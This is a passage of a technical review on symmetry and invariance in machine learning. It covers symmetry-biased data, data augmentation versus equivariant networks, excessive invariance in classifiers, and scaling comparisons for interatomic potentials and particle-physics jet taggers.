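### When the invariance is true but the data are symmetry-biased

An invariant model cannot use the orientation of an input, even when orientation would help predict the answer. This matters only if the data are symmetry-biased, meaning that some orientations are more common than others, and it is often hard to see whether they are. Lawrence and colleagues propose randomly transforming half of a data set, leaving the other half unchanged, and training a small network to tell which half an example comes from. The network's accuracy on new examples measures the bias.

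An accuracy of 50% means the network detects no preferred orientation. The highest possible accuracy depends on the group. If all digits are upright and we apply random quarter turns, a quarter of the turned digits end up upright, so the best possible classifier gets 87.5% right. On handwritten digits the network reached 86.9%.

Scientific data sets were also strongly biased. On QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules, the network distinguished original molecules from rotated copies 98.3% of the time, probably because the software that calculated the atoms' positions placed the molecules according to a convention. Its accuracy was 94% on the 3D shapes in ModelNet40, and 95% at detecting whether the list of atoms had been shuffled in text descriptions of crystals.

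Lawrence and colleagues then measured how augmentation affects accuracy on such data. The first four rows of the table come from the same kind of graph Transformer, and the last comes from a separate equivariant design. The dipole moment measures how unevenly electric charge is spread over a molecule.

| Training | Test | ModelNet40, accuracy | QM9, error in the size of the dipole moment (debye) |
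|---|---|---|---|
| Original orientations | Original orientations | 78.1% | 0.275 |
| Random rotations | Original orientations | 62.0% | 0.245 |
| Random rotations | Random rotations | 62.4% | 0.243 |
| Original orientations | Random rotations | 16.9% | 0.471 |
| Equivariant network | Any orientation | 60.1% | 0.131 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points on aligned shapes, which are the in-distribution test for the original data. But under the transformation shift in the fourth row, the accuracy of the network without augmentation falls to 17%. Augmentation gives higher average accuracy on a mix of aligned and randomly oriented test shapes when more than about 26% are randomly oriented.

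A loss of this kind may also partly explain why PointNet with vector features was less accurate than ordinary PointNet on upright shapes. The size of the loss depends on the experiment, since training DGCNN on all rotations hardly reduced its accuracy. The upright shapes in that experiment were already randomly rotated about the vertical axis, so they contained less information about orientation.

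On QM9, augmentation lowered the error for most of those tested properties, even on molecules in their original orientation, and did little harm to the other properties.

### Does orientation predict the label?

The difference between the two data sets may lie in what an input's orientation reveals about its label. To measure this, Lawrence and colleagues use an equivariant network with random weights to assign an orientation to each input. They then use a second network to predict the label from this orientation alone. They repeat the measurement after rotating every input at random, which removes any information the orientation contained about the label.

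On ModelNet40, predicting an object's category from its orientation alone was correct 12.5% of the time across 40 categories, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. Using orientation reduced the prediction error on three QM9 properties by only 3 to 5%. As a check, the molecules in another data set were rotated so that every dipole moment pointed along the same axis. Using orientation then reduced the error to about a third, and a network trained without augmentation predicted the dipole moment better than an equivariant one.

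The orientation of QM9 molecules carries little information, which explains why augmentation does little harm there, but not why it helps. It may help because parts of a molecule occur in many orientations even if whole molecules do not. Lawrence and colleagues found that the accuracy of their test for orientation bias fell from 98.3% on whole molecules to 65.9% on small neighbourhoods of atoms. A network that recognises a chemical group in any orientation can therefore reuse what it learns about that group. They have not shown that this causes the benefit, and augmentation hurts on ModelNet40 even though small patches of its shapes are also nearly unbiased.

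Their theorems on linear regression describe the same conflict. With more training examples than features, fitting only invariant weights lowers the expected in-distribution error, even if the data are biased, and training on every transformed copy of the data gives the same result. Averaging an ordinary fit afterwards is riskier. In the earlier example with two features of variance 1 and 0.01, averaging raises the error from 0.043 s² to 0.54 s², because it moves half of the error in the poorly determined second weight onto the first feature, which varies more.

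When a model has more features than training examples, as many neural networks do, even augmentation can increase the expected error. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for data that vary mainly along a few directions, each of which combines an invariant feature with a non-invariant one. The non-invariant feature then contains useful information about the invariant one, but augmentation prevents the model from using that information.

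Such information improves a model's results on in-distribution tests but may be absent elsewhere. The orientation of a ModelNet40 shape, for example, helps only because someone aligned the shapes in the collection. A model that relies on this alignment may fail when a robot encounters a chair lying on its side.

### Symmetric inputs force symmetric outputs

If a transformation g leaves an input x unchanged (gx = x), then an equivariant model f gives f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x), so g must also leave the output unchanged. The output therefore has every symmetry of the input, and may have more.

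Suppose a crystal is made of square cells that stretch into rectangles when it cools, and a network has to predict the new shape from the old one. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but swaps the long and short sides of the rectangle, so an equivariant network has to predict another square. Xie and Smidt (2024) point out in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* that many physical systems lose symmetry in this way.

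Lawrence, Xie and Smidt (2023), in their section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems*, describe two ways to understand the problem. The input may lack information, such as a slight pressure from one side that determines which way the cell stretches. The gradient of the training loss can then show what kind of extra input the network needs. Alternatively, both rectangles may be equally valid outcomes. An unconstrained network trained to minimise squared error then does no better, because the average of the two rectangles is a square.

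When several outcomes are equally valid, Xie and Smidt give the network an additional object that breaks the symmetry. For the square, this could be a line along one of the two axes. The network is still equivariant when we rotate the square and the line together, and each choice of line can produce one of the two rectangles.

*Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes a related method that gives the network a reference orientation R as a second input. If f(gx, gR) = g f(x, R), the network keeps the known benefits of equivariance for generalisation. It can also distinguish a 6 from a 9, because turning a digit together with an arrow that marks "up" does not change its label, while turning the digit alone can. But a digit turned relative to its arrow is no longer in the orbit of a training example, so the equal-error theorem does not cover it.

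### Features that lose more than they must

A network can also lose information that equivariance would allow it to keep, depending on the degree of its hidden features. A feature of degree l consists of 2l + 1 numbers that change together when the input rotates. A degree-0 feature is a scalar, a degree-1 feature is a vector, and features of higher degree describe finer directional patterns.

Suppose three identical atoms sit at the corners of a triangle, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). These three vectors sum to zero however the triangle is turned. The sum of the matrices vvᵀ, one for each vector v, is also the same in every orientation within the plane, 1.5 times the identity matrix. Detecting the orientation requires products of at least three coordinates. For example, the sum of x³ over the corners changes from 0.75 to −0.75 when the triangle turns by 60 degrees.

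Cen, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Are High-Degree Representations Really Unnecessary in Equivariant Graph Neural Networks?* that outputs of degree 1, and of certain other degrees, are always zero for such symmetric structures. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) give a method in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* for calculating how much symmetry each degree adds. For a flat ring of k equally spaced atoms, with k greater than 2, the lowest degree that adds no symmetry is k, so a triangle needs degree 3 and a square needs degree 4.

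Experiments tested this by checking whether two kinds of network gave different features for a structure and a rotated copy of it. The differences were either above 0.001 or below 0.000001, exactly as the theory predicts. Using up to four layers and 16 copies of each feature did not help if the degree was wrong. Choosing suitable degrees fixes the problem and keeps the network exactly equivariant.

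Lin and colleagues also predicted how easily an electric field distorts QM9 molecules, using features of one degree at a time. The degree made little difference for most molecules, but the error was much larger for molecules so symmetric that all features of the chosen degree were zero.

The strict limit applies only when the input is exactly symmetric. *Spectral symmetry fingerprints in equivariant representations* (2026) reports experiments in which the missing parts of the features returned quickly when a symmetric structure was slightly distorted. The problem therefore probably matters more for perfect crystals than for moving molecules, which are rarely exactly symmetric.

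### Ignoring changes that matter

In the two-feature example, the unconstrained model with weights (1, 0) ignored x2 because x2 never varied in training. The model was therefore invariant to changes in x2, although these changes alter the right answer and nobody had built this invariance in. Requiring the weights to be equal built in a correct invariance and removed the incorrect one.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that image classifiers learn such excessive invariances too. They built an invertible network, so any image can be reconstructed from the numbers in the final layer. The classification uses only some of these numbers, the scores for the 1,000 classes. They combined the scores of one photograph with the unused numbers of another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second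 photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A standard network had the same weakness. These artificial images are out-of-distribution, but they are not transformed copies of training images in the sense used here.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the classes in training, but not for using all the evidence. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. Relevant information then has to go into the scores.

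Trying to make networks robust can increase their excessive invariance. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an attacker changes each pixel by up to a fixed amount. This treats the right answer as invariant to all such changes, although some of them alter it. No useful network could keep its answer in this way for every image, because repeated small changes can turn any image into any other, so the network would have to give all images the same label.

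Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered images of handwritten digits so that people would see a different digit. They tested a network proven to keep at least 87% accuracy, measured by the original labels, when each pixel changes by up to 40% of the brightness range. On 100 digits altered by a program within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

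Networks trained to resist larger pixel changes agreed with people less often. Training that also included small rotations and shifts, which do preserve the label, improved agreement, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than a network with no defence.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to label small photographs from CIFAR-10 that had been altered to fool a robust network. They estimate that about 10% of the altered photographs no longer fitted their original labels. A network that scored 100% on this benchmark would therefore be excessively invariant, because it would still give those photographs their original labels.

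Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied networks that classify the points of a graph partly by their connections. They used artificial graphs in which each point's most likely class can be calculated, and changed the connections until a different class became more likely. Every network they tested still tended to predict the original class after the change. Letting the networks use the known labels of other points greatly reduced this tendency without lowering accuracy.

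In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until a network's internal response to it matched the response to a natural image or sound. When they matched responses in the late layers of standard models, people could rarely recognise the result. Some changes to the models' design or training made the results more recognisable, but for every vision and hearing model they tested, people still recognised them much less often than natural images or sounds. Other networks tended to have trouble with the same examples as people did, which suggests that many of these invariances are specific to a single network.

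More recent models have related weaknesses. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) found that two widely used kinds of image encoder, OpenCLIP and DINOv3, can match nearly blank images to specific targets.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) tested six models on questions about pictures, after blurring the part of each picture that the question was about. The output probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a sample of these questions, a simple classifier detected the blur from the image encoders' features with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' preferred answers changed only 2% to 11% of the time. The encoders' features therefore contained information about the blur that the rest of the model mostly did not use. An unchanged answer is not always a mistake, because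 the blurred region or the rest of the picture may still show enough to answer the question.

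## Do more data and larger models make built-in invariances unnecessary?

Building in a false invariance limits a model's accuracy, and building in a true one can make the model slower or force it to discard information. Designers could avoid both problems if a network learned the true invariances when given enough data.

### The argument for leaving symmetry to the data

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a general form of this argument in 2019 and called it the "bitter lesson". *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) summarises it as the claim that attempts to build in knowledge such as symmetry often lose in the long run, because models learn the same structure as they grow.

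AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is a prominent example. According to *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), it relaxed the strict equivariance constraints of earlier versions. It relies on data augmentation instead. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) studied Proteína, a more recent network of similar design that generates protein backbones and also learns rotations from augmented data.

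The success of these systems does not show how well they would have worked with built-in symmetry. To find out, researchers have to train comparable networks with and without it, at several sizes.

### Rigid bodies: half the loss at equal compute

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison with simulated collisions. Each scene contains 3 to 10 rigid objects with surfaces made of triangles, with an average of about 5,500 triangles per scene. Given the objects' positions at two moments, a network must predict their positions at a third. Training and test scenes come from the same simulator, so the test is in-distribution.

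Only one of the two Transformers was exactly equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, but the other still had a lot of built-in structure. Its predictions did not depend on the order of the triangles, and it moved each object as a rigid whole.

Brehmer and colleagues varied the training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The loss followed a power law, F/C^γ, where C is the number of operations and γ is the scaling exponent. A larger exponent means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The fits were

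1.03/C^0.268 for the unconstrained Transformer, and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

At 10¹⁸ operations, these give losses of about 0.000015 for the unconstrained network and 0.000008 for the equivariant one. The unconstrained network needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

The equivariant network's advantage may be smaller in practice because it used the hardware less efficiently. Two models with the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. If the equivariant network takes ten times as long for the same number of operations, most of the 13-fold saving disappears.

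With 1,000 times more compute, the fitted loss falls to 16% of its original value for the unconstrained network and to 20% for the equivariant one. If extrapolated, the two curves would meet at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. But the uncertainty intervals of the exponents overlap almost completely, so the data do not show whether the gap closes, stays constant or widens.

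In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the unconstrained network did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when the networks were trained on the same examples thousands of times. When they were trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still had the lower loss. In this experiment, augmentation could therefore make up for a shortage of data but not for a shortage of compute.

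### Interatomic potentials: different exponents

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a much larger effect in interatomic potentials. They trained four kinds of message-passing network on up to 34 million molecules and tested them on 27,000 others from the same collection, so this is again an in-distribution test. In these networks, each atom repeatedly updates its features using those of its neighbours. The last column of the table shows what the fitted exponents imply if the power laws continue to hold.

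| Network | How it handles rotation | Scaling exponent for compute | Loss after 1,000 times more compute, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 0.37 |
| EGNN | Scalar and vector features | 0.173 | 0.30 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.17 |
| eSEN | Tensor features of higher degree | 0.403 | 0.06 |

If the plain network and eSEN started with the same loss, eSEN's loss after this increase would be one sixth of the plain network's. The plain network would need about 300 million times more compute to reduce its loss to 6% of the original value. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, so using the hardware more slowly does not cancel the advantage here.

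However, symmetry is not the only difference between these networks:

- GemNet-OC has a larger exponent than EGNN, although its features are only scalars. Its messages can depend on four atoms at once, which lets it describe more complicated arrangements.
- Raising the highest degree of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 increased its exponent. Both versions are exactly equivariant, so the improvement must come from finer directional detail.
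- The plain network became less accurate when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added layers at a fixed number of weights, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. It may simply be a weak design.

Comparing the plain network with EGNN probably comes closest to isolating the effect of symmetry, and the difference is modest (0.37 against 0.30). Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that having fewer dimensions to learn cannot alone explain the large changes in the exponent. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes only three of them.

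Augmentation did not change the plain network's power-law exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the network on 1% of the data for 100 passes without augmentation, it eventually overfitted and stopped following the power law. Augmentation restored the exponent to about 0.14, the same as with fresh data, and the gap between the plain network and eSEN continued to grow with compute. Adding a loss term for symmetry did not change the exponent either.

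### Why the two studies find different exponents

Both studies also fitted the loss as a function of the number of weights N and the amount of training data D:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β.

Compute C is proportional to N × D. As C grows, the best allocation keeps the two loss terms in a fixed ratio, so N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the loss falls as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

For rigid bodies, equivariance made the loss fall faster with more data (β rose from 0.38 to 0.73) but more slowly with more weights (α fell from 0.91 to 0.35), and the two changes nearly cancelled. For molecules, the loss fell faster with both in eSEN than in the plain network, with β rising from 0.31 to 0.75 and α from 0.28 to 0.82.

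The best way to divide extra compute between model size and training data differs too. Brehmer and colleagues' fits imply that, with 1,000 times more compute, the unconstrained Transformer should be about 8 times larger and train on 130 times more data, while the equivariant one should be about 110 times larger and train on only 9 times more data. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study, model size and data should each grow roughly 30-fold for the same increase in compute, for all four networks.

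Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant Transformer can represent free motion and gravity with very few weights, but needs many more to model collisions precisely. If so, its scaling exponents depend on that task and design, and need not hold for other equivariant networks.

### How many examples does each symmetry need?

Bigi and colleagues estimate how hard it is to learn each symmetry of an interatomic potential through augmentation. They assume that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), so the transformed copies have to cover the possible positions at that spacing.

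For rotations, they consider an atom 4 Å from the centre of its neighbourhood. It can be anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4² ≈ 201 Å². Dividing by (0.1 Å)² gives about 20,000 copies. The table gives their estimates for four symmetries.

| Symmetry | Transformed copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reversing all coordinates) | 2, including the original |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifts, in a crystal cell 10 Å wide | About 1,000,000 |
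| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

A molecule in empty space can be shifted in infinitely many ways, which explains why nearly all current potentials build in invariance to shifts and to renumbering of the atoms, while several learn rotational invariance from the data. In this field, "unconstrained" usually refers only to rotation.

The figure for rotation is rough. It counts the directions in which one atom can lie, but the neighbourhood can also rotate about that direction. Covering those rotations at the same spacing would multiply the figure by about 250, to 5 million. However, a large data set already contains similar neighbourhoods in many orientations, and a network can interpolate between them.

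Whether to build in a symmetry also depends on how much it slows the network. Shen and colleagues point out that a Transformer ignores the order of its inputs if the designer leaves out information about their positions. This doesn't slow the network, so there is little reason to learn that symmetry from data. Networks with exact rotation equivariance, however, can be 10 to 100 times slower than others, partly because programmers have optimised them less.

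### A large potential without built-in rotation symmetry

Bigi and colleagues tested how well a model can learn rotation symmetry from data. They trained a potential called PET, with 730 million weights, on three large collections of materials. PET applies a Transformer to each atom's neighbours. It has no built-in rotation symmetry and trains on randomly rotated structures instead.

The Matbench Discovery benchmark tests how well models predict which crystals are stable. Its crystals come from a separate collection, so the test is only loosely in-distribution. PET's F1 score, which accounts for both missed stable crystals and false alarms, was 0.924. Among the leading open models it was compared with, the equivariant eSEN scored 0.925 and the equivariant NequIP 0.906. On an error measure for crystal vibrations, PET had the lowest error at 0.119, compared with 0.125 for NequIP and 0.170 for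 eSEN.

A smaller version of PET, with 190 million weights, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of an in-distribution test set from SPICE, a collection of small molecules and protein fragments. It had lower force errors on five of the seven parts.

Some details qualify the result. PET made three times as many passes through the SPICE training data as eSEN, although Bigi and colleagues judge from the models' speeds that the total compute was similar. For the Matbench scores, they averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, but this noticeably changed only the accuracy of the predicted crystal shapes. PET also needs less computation than its number of weights suggests, because most of the additional weights process atoms, and there are 30 to 50 times fewer atoms than pairs of neighbours.

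The remaining asymmetry can change the outcome of a calculation. Titanium's body-centred cubic crystal is highly symmetric but unstable at low temperature. An equivariant model cannot break the symmetry of its input, so a search for a stable structure that starts from this crystal never leaves it. PET's small errors push the crystal into a more stable arrangement. This is an advantage for titanium, but small errors can also distort crystals that should stay symmetric. When Bigi and colleagues let 257,000 crystals relax, software detected the original symmetry in only 70% of the results with a strict tolerance, and in 88% with a tolerance ten times looser.

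For some properties, exact equivariance also takes a lot of computation to provide in full. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested MACE on quantities that describe the electrons in gold and vary with direction up to degree 6. Each model was fitted to one 64-atom structure and tested on 99 similar ones. When MACE's features stopped at a lower degree than the target, it could often fit the training structure by multiplying features together, but it did no better on the new structures than a model that always predicts zero. MACE succeeded when its features went up to the degree of the target. In a straightforward implementation, the computation needed to combine features grows with the sixth power of the degree, so going from degree 2 to degree 6 multiplies it by 729. PET has no such limit on degree.

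### How and when networks learn rotation

Shen and colleagues measured what share of a network's squared error comes from imperfect equivariance when the network has to learn the symmetry. They split the error in the same way as Elesedy and Zaidi, and used held-out data that resembled the training data.

This share fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps for Proteína, a potential called EScAIP, and VoxMol, a network that removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. Network size, from 1 million to 400 million weights, made little difference. With 500 training molecules, processed one at a time, EScAIP reached its low point during the fourth pass through them, after at most 2,000 rotated examples. That is far below the estimate of 20,000 copies of a single structure, probably because the network can learn the same symmetry from the neighbourhoods of different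 atoms.

Rotation is easy to learn because of the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions of weight space and is almost flat in others. For EScAIP, the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature was about 1,000 times smaller for the symmetry part of the loss than for the rest.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* reports that, at the end of training, imperfect symmetry accounted for 0.006% of EScAIP's loss and less than 5% of the loss for the other two networks. But when EScAIP was trained on very small data sets of 500 or 5,000 molecules, its equivariance error rose again as training continued.

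Domina and colleagues followed the same process inside PET by splitting its outputs into parts that behave like scalars, vectors and higher tensors under rotation. Before training, almost all of the output behaved like a scalar, so the energy predictions were already nearly invariant. After about 20 passes through the data, the predicted forces suddenly began to behave like vectors. The directional part of the stress, a tensor that describes how a material pulls on its surroundings, took about 200 passes. How quickly a network learns a symmetry therefore depends on the quantity it predicts.

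In the trained model, the equivariance error was typically 10% of the total error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. These figures look larger than Shen and colleagues' partly because they compare unsquared errors, and squaring them gives roughly 1%, 10% and 7%. The force figure is also for forces that the network outputs directly, which are harder to make equivariant than forces computed from the energy.

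Larger models learn the symmetry better. Abbott and colleagues trained PET networks of several sizes to predict properties such as how molecules respond to electric fields. As the networks grew, both the prediction error and the equivariance error fell.

### How exact is the learned symmetry?

In October 2026, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* compared 64 trained potentials on physical rules that the true energy obeys exactly. One test rotates small clusters of atoms and measures how far the predicted energies and forces depart from the rule for rotations. The score is exp(−d/λ), where d is the departure and λ sets the strictness, so a model with no departure scores 1.

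Most models with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98. PET and two other families without it, ORB and AllScAIP, scored close to 0. The low score doesn't contradict PET's accuracy, because the test is very strict. With λ at 0.001, a departure of 0.008 gives a score of 0.0003. Every model was also tested on the same clusters, which did not come from any model's training data, so they may have been less familiar than the molecules on which Shen and colleagues measured symmetry.

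Bigi and colleagues estimate that inversion is the easiest symmetry to learn, since it needs only one additional copy. Yet two PET models did badly on a test of inversion and reflection, scoring 0.03 and 0.30. So did several models that build in rotation but not inversion, including versions of eSEN that scored 0.04 to 0.15. Other models without any guarantee passed, and the size of the training set did not predict which ones. A symmetry that is easy to learn is therefore not always learned well, perhaps because training does too little to correct an error that hardly affects the loss.

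Rounding also affects these scores. The 14 models that can calculate in double precision had a median overall score of 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the other 50. All 14 belong to two model families, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of precision from that of design.

Users can reduce many of these errors after training. Averaging the predicted stress over a structure and its inverted copy makes the prediction obey the inversion rule exactly, but doubles the computation. For simulations of moving atoms, Bigi and colleagues recommend randomly rotating the structure at every step, which prevents errors from accumulating in one direction and adds almost no computation.

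### Particle physics: symmetry helps when geometry matters

*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (Favaro, Plehn and colleagues, 2026) tested a different symmetry at a larger scale. Proton collisions produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and a network has to identify what kind of particle started each jet. The laws of physics are the same for observers with different orientations or different constant velocities, a property called Lorentz symmetry. The direction of the beam and the shape of the detector break this symmetry, so the equivariant networks received extra inputs that let them learn the departures from it.

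Favaro and colleagues trained networks of up to about 45 million weights on three sets of roughly 100 million simulated jets and tested them in-distribution. Unlike the two studies above, they allowed for a floor that the loss approaches as the network grows: loss = floor + B/N^β. The table compares a plain Transformer with the best equivariant one, L-GATr-slim.

| Data set | Floor, plain | Floor, equivariant | Exponent β, plain | Exponent β, equivariant |
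|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop (top quarks) | 0.2335 | 0.2196 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| JetClass (ten kinds of jet) | 0.4030 | 0.3706 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| JetSet (jets from different kinds of quark) | 0.4203 | 0.4198 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

On the first two data sets, the fits imply that even a very large plain Transformer would not catch up unless its data or training changed. On JetClass, the plain Transformer has the larger exponent only because its loss levels off sooner, at a worse value. An exponent therefore means little without the floor, the value at which the loss levels off. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh set the floor to zero, as do Brehmer and colleagues, so their exponents are not directly comparable with these.

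On JetSet the symmetry hardly helped. The most useful inputs there are the distances by which the particles' tracks miss the collision point, rather than the particles' momenta, and the networks received these distances as plain numbers that the symmetry does not act on. Within JetClass, too, the symmetry helped very little for Higgs bosons that decay into bottom quarks, which leave distinctive tracks, though it helped a lot for top quarks that decay into other quarks.

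Pretraining can replace much of the built-in symmetry. *Explicit or Implicit?* (Bresó-Pla, Greif and colleagues, 2026) compared L-GATr, a Lorentz-equivariant Transformer trained from scratch, with OmniLearn, which has no built-in Lorentz symmetry but was pretrained on 100 million jets. On three tasks that required distinguishing almost identical sets of collisions, the two were equally accurate within statistical precision. L-GATr's results on the first task varied greatly between runs, and the comparison uses its best ones. OmniLearn's results were stable, but its pretraining used 128 GPUs.

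Built-in invariances and large-scale pretraining can also work together. Favaro and colleagues pretrained L-GATr-slim, with 48 million weights, on 100 million jets and then trained it further to recognise top quarks. It was about as accurate as a newer version of OmniLearn with 423 million weights and ten times as much pretraining data. The two models accepted equally few false top quarks when set to accept half of the real ones, but the larger model accepted fewer when set to accept only 30%.

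### How can all these results be true?

The choice of unconstrained model explains much of the disagreement. PET equals or beats eSEN, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's most successful network. Their experiments therefore show that eSEN scales better than a plain message-passing network, but not better than every network without rotation symmetry. Nobody has yet measured PET's scaling exponent under the same conditions. PET's results show that a good unconstrained design can be as accurate as the best equivariant models. They don't show that PET succeeded because the symmetry was removed.

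The small equivariance errors also don't rule out a large benefit from building the symmetry in. If imperfect symmetry causes 2% of a network's squared error, averaging its outputs over all rotations can remove only that 2%. But the network may have used weights and training examples to learn the symmetry, and averaging does not recover them. The temperature sensors showed this, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw something similar when they averaged the plain network's predictions over rotations. The loss fell by a constant factor, with little further gain after a few rotations, and the exponent did not change.

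The studies also hold different things constant, such as the number of operations or the training time. At equal numbers of operations, the equivariant network had half the loss of the unconstrained one on rigid bodies. A developer who can train for longer, or who needs fast predictions, may still do better with an unconstrained network. Shen and colleagues argue that equivariant models will do better at equal training time only if they run nearly as fast as ordinary networks. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments, equivariant models did better despite being slower, so the result depends on the particular designs and how well programmers have optimised them.

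### What happens on unfamiliar data?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from test data that resemble the training data, so they provide little evidence about whether scale can replace built-in symmetry under a distribution shift. Augmentation covers rotations of familiar molecules, and the measured equivariance errors there are small. There is much less evidence about new kinds of molecules.

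*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) trained Transformers without built-in rotation symmetry on 4 million molecules and tested them on 2.8 million molecules with unfamiliar chemical compositions. After five passes through the data, a network that relied on augmentation had a force error of 180 meV/Å with 14 million weights and 485 meV/Å with 302 million. The larger network was probably far from fully trained, but the result shows that size alone doesn't guarantee better use of augmented data.

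Adding a loss term that encourages equivariance in the hidden features reduced the large network's force error to 58 meV/Å, and training for 80 passes through the data reduced it further, to 14.7. Two equivariant models, GemNet-OC and a medium-sized eSEN, had errors of 9.0 and 6.8 on the same molecules. The energy errors were closer, at 1.6 meV per atom for the large network and 1.1 and 1.3 for the equivariant models. The equivariant models were still more accurate under this shift, but the comparison does not show whether the shift widened the gap.

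## When is a soft constraint better than a hard one?

Elhag, Raja and colleagues greatly reduced their large Transformer's error on unfamiliar molecules by adding a loss term that encouraged equivariance, but two exactly equivariant networks were still more accurate. In other experiments, soft constraints have beaten hard ones, mostly where the symmetry was only approximate.

### The case for a soft bias

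Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and that a model should be able to represent any function that might be true but prefer simple or symmetric ones. Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. When the data lie on a line, the fit is a line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit, but the model can still use those powers to fit a complicated curve. When tested in-distribution on three problems of different complexity, this polynomial was at least as accurate as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the size of the training set.

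A standard bound explains why such flexibility can cost so little. Before seeing any data, the designer gives each candidate function a probability P, and these probabilities add up to 1. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the function that training selects satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where n is the number of training examples. The number of candidates does not appear in the bound. Suppose the designer allows only invariant functions and gives the selected one a probability of one in a million. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.092. If the designer instead reserves half of the total probability for functions that break the symmetry, P halves, but the square root rises only to 0.094. However, the bound assumes that the test data come from the training distribution, so it gives no reason to expect a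 soft constraint to work under a transformation shift.

How much symmetry to impose is the subject of Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*. Imposing more symmetry leaves fewer functions to choose from, which reduces the error that comes from limited data, but it may exclude the true function. Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. For a finite group, the part of Petrache and Trivedi's bound that depends on the amount of symmetry has the form

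C²λ^(2/d) + C₁/√(nλ),

where λ is the share of the group's transformations that the model respects exactly, d is the dimension of the group, and C and C₁ are constants. As λ grows, the first term rises and the second falls, so the best value can lie in between. With d = 1, C = C₁ = 0.04 and a million examples, it is λ ≈ 0.13. With a hundred times more data it falls to about 0.05, so the bound favours less built-in symmetry as data accumulate.

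These values don't show how much symmetry to impose in practice, because C depends on how quickly the true function changes with the input, not on how badly it breaks the symmetry. The formula can therefore give partial symmetry as the best choice even when the full symmetry is exact. A sharper intermediate result in the same paper avoids this problem. If the true function is exactly equivariant, imposing the full symmetry rules out nothing useful, and the trade-off disappears. These theorems also assume that the test data come from the training distribution.

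### A penalty in the two-feature example

In the example with two swapped features, every training input has x2 = 0 and the right answer is x1. For the single training example (1, 0), a linear model with a soft constraint minimises

(w1 − 1)² + β(w1 − w2)² + 0.1(w1² + w2²).

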